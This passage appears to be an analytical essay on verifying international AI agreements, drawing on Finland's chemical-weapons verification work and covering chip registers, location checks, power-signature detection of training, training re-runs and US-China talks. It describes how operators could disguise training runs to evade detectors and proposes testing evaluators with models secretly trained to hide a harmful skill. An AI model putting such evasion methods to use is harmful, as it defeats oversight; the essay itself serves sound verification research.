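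An agreement to pause some training could still let companies serve the models they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes such an agreement. The agreement would monitor training above certain compute thresholds and restrict or prohibit it, but allow inference. Inspectors would have to tell training and inference apart on the same chips.

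If the agreement required safety tests before a model's release, inspectors would need the test results and proof that the company released the same model that was tested.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task much as the CWC does. Inspectors must check that declared computing was what the operator claimed, and that no undeclared computing took place, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper covers only large projects, which use thousands of chips for several months.

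### How accurate the count must be

Suppose a country declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The run takes:

5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

If the country also has 2,000 undeclared chips, they can perform 2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.25 × 10⁷ = 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. This is only 2 per cent of the declared run, but it reaches a legal threshold. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

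To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to count the chips to within about 2 per cent. If the hidden chips could run for a whole year, about 800 would be enough, so the count would have to be accurate to within 0.8 per cent. In a country with a million chips, 2,000 hidden chips would be 0.2 per cent of the total.

With a higher compute threshold, inspectors could miss more chips without missing a violation. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would need 20,000 hidden chips to reach that in 145 days. A US executive order used the same figure for its reporting rule, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

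Inspectors also need to know how fast the declared chips are running. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is about 40 per cent of its maximum. If each declared chip actually performed 4.08 × 10¹⁴, the operator would gain another 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as from the 2,000 hidden chips. Baker and colleagues list estimating this rate among the problems researchers still have to solve.

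### Counting and locating chips

The most developed proposals come from American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that the United States could introduce in about a year, and suggests they could also help monitor an international agreement.

The basic tool is a register of serial numbers and owners, which inspectors compare with the chips they find. Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro, alleging that they had shown inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers after shipping the real servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and use the secret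 cryptographic key inside it to confirm its identity.

Inspectors could also choose registered chips at random and ask their owners to send them in within 24 to 48 hours. If 2,000 of 100,000 registered chips had left the country, a request for 150 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. This would disturb a data centre very little, because staff already remove chips that develop faults. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of a group of 1,056 chips a year for this reason, which would be 450 a year in a stock of 100,000. But the method cannot find chips that were never registered.

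A chip's location can be checked remotely by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is probably no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A slow answer is much less informative about the chip's location, because a busy network also causes delays. Someone could also falsify the result by manipulating the connection or taking control of a server.

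The method is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

Timing works only for chips that are switched on and connected, so it cannot find a hidden data centre. In the simulation described below, one chip and its share of the site's overhead draw up to about 1.1 kilowatts, so 2,000 chips would need up to about 2.2 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site could supply. IFP, an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to search for unreported data centres with satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records. Avellar and Grunewald point out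 that nuclear inspectors who concentrated on particular facilities failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s.

### Telling training from inference by its power use

In a known data centre, power use can indicate what the chips are doing. During large-scale training, chips calculate together and then exchange results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Inference handles a changing mix of requests, so its power use lacks this regular pattern. Researchers tested this idea in four studies in 2026, measuring at different distances from the chip.

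*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. This adds almost no overhead, but the readings pass through the operator's software, so the operator could falsify them unless the hardware prevents it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead uses a separate probe clamped around a chip's power cables. An inspector could trust such a probe more, but would need physical access to the machines.

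Both teams used examples to teach a computer program to recognise AI training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe, but taught the program only what the declared work looks like. The program raises an alarm at anything else, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how someone might cheat. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) moved the meter to the power supply of a whole data centre, where it would be much easier to install.

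| Study | What the researchers measured | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip, in 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | Found 48–88% of the hardest cases, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip over 23.4 hours | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods | Found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within 3 seconds |
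| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | Found at least 96% of runs in five minutes | Missed up to 73% in five minutes, but found at least 87% within a day |

A program that is highly accurate on single chips can still raise too many false alarms at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training runs as training. Applied once to each of 100,000 chips doing only inference, it would flag about 3,000, more than the 2,000 chips an inspector might be looking for. Repeated measurements would help unless the program kept making the same mistake about the same kind of work.

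The whole-site method has a more manageable error rate. Kimpson and colleagues allowed one false alarm per 1,000 day-long observations. If inspectors monitored 100 data centres every day, they would investigate about 36 false alarms a year. The meter is also simple, since it needs only two readings a second.

Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The disguise that worked best against the whole-site meter did not slow the chips, but in small trials the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a model equally well. A government might still accept the delay or the extra compute for a model with military value.

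The evidence has large gaps. Both probe studies tested one chip at a time, always an Nvidia H200 NVL, and Kimpson's test model was tiny by current standards. The whole-site result comes entirely from simulated data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. Equipment that smooths a site's power use would weaken the signal, and grid operators have legitimate reasons to want it.

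Kimpson also found that the program depends on clean reference recordings, a problem the Finnish chemists would have recognised. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the declared work, the program may later miss hidden training.

### Re-running part of a declared run

Power readings can show that training took place, but not which model the operator trained or with what data. An inspector could check these by repeating part of the calculation. Each training step turns one state of the model into the next by a known procedure. The operator saves the state at regular intervals and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each saved state, a short code that stops matching if anyone changes the file. The inspector then picks some intervals, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next saved state. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind.

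Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the operator has falsified 300. An inspector who repeats ten intervals chosen at random has a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one false interval. If the operator has falsified only ten, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and repeating 100 intervals would raise it to only 65 per cent.

Checking large runs also takes a lot of computing. Checking one per cent of the run in the earlier example would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1,000 of the inspector's own chips running for 145 days. Spot checks can expose a largely invented record with a manageable amount of computing, but small changes are much harder to catch.

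In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to make small changes easier to catch. Their software takes a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every step, so an undeclared change must either affect many weights or show up in the fingerprint. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their largest test, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

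Liu and Sharma designed their system so that researchers could prove what data they had used to train a model. It relies on trainers being unable to forge protected software on their own computers, and a state's intelligence service would be more capable of doing so than most researchers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, could offer stronger guarantees, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow. One system they cite takes just under a second per step for a model with only 10 million weights.

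Even an honest repeat of a computation may give a slightly different answer, because computers round their results, which makes the order of the operations matter. With three significant figures, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that such differences can build up over a run, so a mismatch does not prove cheating. A cheat could therefore blame a real change on rounding.

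Researchers are addressing this in two ways. *DiFR* (2025) uses statistics to judge whether a difference in a model's answers is small enough to have an innocent cause. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inference can be repeated exactly if the inspector knows the key factors that affect the result. Operators and inspectors would have to agree on these conditions first, much as the Finnish laboratories fixed gas flow and temperature. The paper's result covers only inference, so it does not show that anyone can exactly repeat a training run on thousands of chips.

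Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that the British hardware firm was building in summer 2026. The pilot combines the DiFR method with network taps, which record the data passing between machines, on a rack of H200 chips. A rack is much smaller than a data centre, but the pilot should show whether the parts work together.

### Hardware that reports or limits its use

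Inspectors would need to repeat less work if the chips kept records they could trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The second processor could confirm the chip's approximate location or how much compute went into a model. It could also enforce a limit, for example by stopping a run that reached an agreed cap.

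A simpler limit would slow the connections between chips, so that nobody could link enough chips for the largest training runs. Another would require several parties to approve a run with their own cryptographic signatures before it could start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses both.

Many chips can already do part of what verification would require, such as checking that they are running approved software and protecting data during a calculation. However, a rival government would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. It might suspect a hidden function that leaked secrets or switched the chip off in a crisis. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design as an open problem. They also recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, since a chip that can enforce a treaty can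 also be used to coerce its owner.

Separate devices would avoid some of this distrust, because both sides could examine them before installation. Network taps could be added to existing data centres, but nobody has yet shown that the recorded traffic can prove a cluster did only the declared work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds a workable scheme. The scheme requires single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and another data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse confidential records.

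*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) examines what inspectors could learn if they trusted neither the chip nor the computer around it. Timing and memory measurements can still give statistical signs that a chip is busy, but these signs are much weaker evidence than a reliable record of what the chip did.

### Testing the models themselves

An agreement that requires tests before release is hard to verify in practice. The tests must not reveal the model owner's secrets to a rival, and the owner must not be able to submit a weaker model for testing than the one it releases. Secure hardware could run the agreed tests, release only the results and record a fingerprint of the weights. Inspectors could later compare the released model with that fingerprint, or use a method such as DiFR to check its answers.

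MIRI's *Summary* (2026) expects minimal versions of such secure testing soon, but warns that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. It also considers the science of testing immature, because AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

A chemist who finds nothing can report the smallest amount the method would have detected. Evaluators have no comparable figure for a dangerous ability that their tests failed to reveal. This may be a bigger obstacle than security. Baker and colleagues also point out that even if inspectors proved that a model scored below an agreed limit, the model could still be dangerous because the limit was badly chosen.

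### How long it would take

Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of about a year, which includes timing-based location checks, is for enforcing export controls. Export controls are useful if they make smuggling more expensive, but a treaty has to work against a government that controls the data centre, the network and the police. The same methods may therefore need more work before rival states can rely on them.

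*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets. IFP supports investment in these tools but calls none of them mature. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even on an optimistic count, and that most promising technologies still lack a working prototype. The start-up Lucid Computing has begun testing some methods on racks of H100 servers, with a government-funded team trying to defeat those methods.

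Even after engineers finish designing new hardware, it would take time to replace the older chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the full tamper-proof system would mainly go into new chips, while older ones would run for years with few or no guarantees. Governments could shorten the wait by scrapping or sealing old chips, but this would be very expensive.

The optimists are more convincing about rules that tolerate some error. If governments let inspectors into declared data centres, a chip register, random checks and power meters could probably provide useful evidence within a year or two, though someone must first show that the whole-site meter works at a real site. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology and could start sooner, but they are useful only if people are willing to talk.

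The pessimists are probably right to doubt that an exact compute cap between rival states could be verified. Verification would require a count of chips accurate to within a few per cent, a reliable record of what each chip did, and confidence that there were no hidden sites. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress on the open problems.

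IFP concludes from this that if governments wanted a reliable agreement now, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Checking that a data centre is switched off is much easier than checking that it is doing only permitted work, so without better tools, an agreement to slow AI development might in practice have to stop it.

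## Which Finnish steps could be repeated for AI

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems largely carry out. IFP points out that the letter does little to justify its claims and that many different policies would satisfy it. Even so, it is a clearer request for verification tools than anyone had made to Finland when Korhonen chose his subject in 1971.

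In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, as the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Both arrangements might reassure Americans, but neither gives a Chinese inspector any way to check an American company.

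### Choosing one question

In 1972 the Finnish project narrowed its work to nerve agents. An AI project could choose an equally narrow question, such as whether a data centre is training a model or only answering users' requests. Amodo gives this as one of three examples of what an operator might have to prove. The other two are that a data centre runs only a model that has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data.

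The question about training suits a small state because power readings can help answer it. A meter on a site's electricity supply needs no access to the model or its data. Researchers have so far only simulated this method for a whole data centre, so a country with one cooperative operator could learn something new by testing it at a real one.

Nobody has yet made such a choice for AI verification. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay that proposes a design for a verification system, argues that research is held back by a lack of shared vision and too few people. IFP adds that no organisation is responsible for having the tools ready in time. In Finland, one official with a memo filled that gap, and a ministry in another small country could do the same today without a superpower's permission.

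The choice may turn out to be wrong, because governments might agree on rules that a power meter cannot check. Finland took a similar risk by focusing on nerve agents, and the eventual treaty covered much more. The work was still useful because any chemical weapons ban would have needed laboratories that could identify nerve agents.

### Paying for the work before there is a treaty

Finland's foreign ministry told the finance ministry that the chemistry used to detect chemical weapons could also find pesticide residues. Ammann and Dalrymple make a comparable argument for AI in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*. They expect people to adopt AI more widely if hardware can show that a system is secure and does what its supplier claims. IFP suggests that companies could also prove to one another that they had kept dangerous virology data out of training.

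The most obvious customer is an American export-control office. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese users rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials who enforce such limits need to know where chips are and who is using them. But it would be hard to persuade Beijing that a tool developed to keep chips from China was neutral. Finland's pesticide argument avoided this problem because neither bloc had reason to object to residue tests on Finnish crops. A more neutral use for power meters might be to help electricity networks cope with sudden changes in demand from data centres.

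Much of the available research money goes to related subjects:

- Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency offered £100,000 to £3 million per project for secure dealings between AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own (ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026)).
- Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* covers the risks that arise when agents belonging to different people interact.
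- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has a separate programme on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI, which Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes.

Some of this work may help with verification, but none of the three programmes is designed to check compliance with a treaty. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy that would give grants to technical teams, lend them hardware and run prize competitions. It also wants two American research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to start verification programmes. These were still recommendations in August 2026.

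AI verification work also costs more to start than the Finnish project did in 1973, when it had a promise of about €25,000 and the use of university laboratories. IFP estimates that one modern AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. Around 2010, the Finnish foreign ministry gave VERIFIN about €850,000 a year, which might have paid for a few such servers but not a full rack.

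A small state could still afford a useful experiment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes one that uses just two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total. The company also offers researchers free use of a test site in California if they commit to publishing their results, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee that the site will have AI chips.

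### Making reference data

The Finnish chemists measured nearly 150 compounds under fixed conditions. For AI, researchers could build a library of power recordings from machines whose work they know. Each entry would need to state the number and type of chips, the software, the position of the meter and how often it took a reading. The library would also need recordings of inference alone, to serve as blanks, and of training that someone had tried to disguise.

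Researchers can make some of these samples themselves by renting chips and training freely available models on them, much as the Finns synthesised agents they could not buy. But researchers cannot afford to reproduce a run on 100,000 chips. They would need a company to record such a run in its own data centre, and the company might treat its pattern of power use as a trade secret.

Outsiders who want to test the most capable models depend even more on the companies that own them. By May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations (News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*). The companies often supplied versions with fewer safeguards so evaluators could look for dangers to national security. A small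 state has less to offer these companies and usually has no legal power over them.

Power recordings may stay useful for several years, because chips stay in use that long. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, and both 2026 studies that put probes on power cables used a version of it. However, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. A library of recordings that left out Chinese chips would be least useful in the country that American negotiators most want to check, and researchers would probably need Chinese help to add them.

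Software changes faster than chips. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so one training run also includes a lot of inference. If developers rely more on such methods, older recordings may no longer resemble what an inspector needs to recognise.

### Publishing methods that a cheat can read

Lucid Computing's European experiment partly resembles the Blue Books, because the company promises installation instructions and a description of the attacks so that others could repeat the work. The company is building its system inside a government-funded research institute. The 18-month experiment will test whether the system can show where the chips are, how they are used and which model they have loaded. The institute's own experts will try to defeat it, without showing Lucid Computing their plan of attack first, and both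 sides will publish the results even if the system fails.

One of Lucid Computing's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that allows an error of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the European Union's threshold. The company acknowledges that it is not building a "treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to extend such a system from two servers to 100,000 chips. All of this comes from the company's own plan, so its value will depend on what the attackers find.

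Publishing detection methods helps a cheat more in computing than it did in chemistry. A government that has the detection program can disguise some training, run the program on its own power readings and adjust the disguise until the program raises no alarm. A weapons plant cannot experiment so quickly with ways of removing traces from its soil. Computer security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works. An AI inspectorate could make the same assumption and publish its methods, but choose at random which sites to examine and which calculations to repeat.

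### Testing between rivals

Government AI institutes already test models together. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part.

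The same three countries led the network's next exercise, its third, which covered AI agents (Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). The institutes looked at fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

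The British government's AI Security Institute reports that agents passed about 40 per cent of the safety tests in English. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for another. Models in the earlier, conversational exercise had reached about 99 per cent. Because the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, the institutes treat the drop only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

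These percentages measure the models, not how often two institutes would judge the same behaviour the same way. The Finnish tests were designed to measure this kind of agreement among chemists. The AI exercise did examine one possible cause of disagreement, the quality of the language models that institutes use to mark other models' answers.

A bigger problem is that neither the United States nor China is among the nine participants listed for the exercise on languages. US officials could not judge from good agreement between Singapore and Britain whether to believe a Chinese result. In 1991, by contrast, laboratories from the United States, China and the Soviet Union analysed the same set of materials.

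A coordinator could use power recordings to organise something closer to the Finnish tests. It would record the power its own machines draw during known work, send the files to laboratories in rival countries and ask which recordings were made during training. No chips or company secrets would have to cross a border. Unlike samples of rubber and concrete, the files can be copied exactly for every laboratory and don't decay on the way.

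Exact copies also allow a much larger test. In 1991 each laboratory had three blanks, too few to measure a false-positive rate. If a laboratory raised no false alarms in 3,000 independent recordings of inference, its false-positive rate would very probably be below one in 1,000. A hundred data centres could supply 3,000 day-long recordings in 30 days. However, recordings from the same site would resemble one another, so the organisers would also need to make sure the recordings were varied.

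IFP proposes a tougher contest in which national institutes or companies would each run a small cluster of chips under a mock agreement. They could win prizes either for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated. In the Finnish tests, no participant tried to hide anything. Amodo also cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. IFP's contest would be closer to that experiment if a Chinese team took part.

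### Reaching the negotiators

Finland sent its papers to a conference that had rules for hearing outsiders, but the main government talks about AI are between two countries. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and planned to hold the next exchange by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

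Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to let AI start major military operations without human involvement. China also reported a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump rejected global AI rules at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

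Neither leader has publicly explained how anyone would check the military pledge. An officer who approved every recommendation without reading it might satisfy the pledge's wording, and meters in data centres would not detect this.

The incident channel is a more practical place for a small state to help. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. A small state could draft a common report form and test it on past incidents with experts from both countries. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, cautions that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship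 allows.

A third country would have to offer its work through one of the two governments, or through scientists who know both, as Miettinen did through Pugwash. IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop technical capacity together.

Britain has the money to attempt Finland's role. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reported that the government was giving its AI Security Institute an extra 120 million euros, though the article's dollar conversions fit pounds. Reid also describes Britain as trying to be an "honest broker" on AI, which may be difficult for a close American ally.

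Singapore may be better placed because it has close ties with both Washington and Beijing. Its institute helped lead the joint exercises and worked with South Korea's to test whether agents leak sensitive data (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* mentions an updated international consensus on research priorities. These programmes study how models behave. To follow Finland's example, Singapore would also have to work on something treaty inspectors could measure.

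### Examining the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who would have some of the access a treaty inspector needs. Having access does not mean they would notice a dangerous ability, or report one if the company was paying them.

A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would give the assessments to research centres that the US government funds and whose contracts restrict outside work, so the centres would not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. According to the proposal, this would take extra time and resources. It would also leave a foreign government relying on American assessors.

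An AI version of the OPCW's proficiency tests could give evaluators several models, including one that the organisers had secretly trained to hide a harmful skill and an unaltered one as a control. The organisers could then count how often evaluators missed the hidden skill and how often they reported one that wasn't there. A chemistry laboratory's last three grades can cover about 18 months. AI models might change a lot in that time, so AI evaluators would need more frequent tests. The September promises could give evaluators work before a treaty exists, but a rival government would have little reason to trust the evaluators until they had passed a test it had helped to design.

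### How far the comparison holds

Several authors already use the chemical weapons treaty as a model for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the OPCW shows how governments can supervise materials and factories with both peaceful and harmful uses. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would confine nearly all AI chips to declared sites under international monitoring. It cites the treaty's similar rule on declaring chemical weapons production facilities. States have declared 97 of these and verifiably destroyed most of them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues draw lessons from past agreements, including on chemical weapons.

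These comparisons concern the treaty's rules and inspectorate more than the laboratory work that preceded them. The comparison between weapons plants and data centres is also weaker than it looks, because states could destroy the plants but will want to keep using their data centres.

Other authors are more doubtful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes lessons from the OPCW but warns that every such analogy has significant limits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) points out that computing power has a much wider mix of peaceful and military uses than the materials for nuclear weapons. Governments also disagree about whether they can limit their own AI development without endangering national security. A ban on nerve agents required states to give up something with few other uses, while a limit on AI training could also slow their economic growth.

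The difference in evidence may matter even more. Traces of sarin survived steam-cleaning at the Nancekuke plant, but a hidden training run leaves no such residue in a data centre. The operator can move the finished model elsewhere and delete the records, and the chips will look much as they did before. AI inspectors would therefore usually need their meters in place before the run began, whereas chemical inspectors may learn something even if they arrive late.

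AI also changes much faster than chemistry. Sarin has the same structure today as when the Finns measured it, so their chemical reference data could last for decades. IFP estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months, less than half the length of Lucid Computing's test. A method that depends on how a particular model behaves may be out of date before the results appear. This is a good reason to start with chips and electricity, which change more slowly.

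Finland started its project twenty years before the treaty was signed. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. If they are right, a project started in December 2026 would have about two years at most before the change that the July letter's signatories worry about. But Finland did not need all twenty years for technical work. It published the first Blue Book after four years and began its international tests once relations between the blocs had improved. An AI project could collect reference data and plan its first international test at the same time, since it can send digital samples immediately.

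Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. This makes a late start less dangerous if governments admit the inspectors. The inspectors would still need training, agreed procedures and a way to settle disputed results.

Political decisions can come faster than that preparation. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they agreed to limit AI training, they could order power meters the next day, but they would still have to find out whether American and Chinese laboratories interpret the same meter recording the same way.
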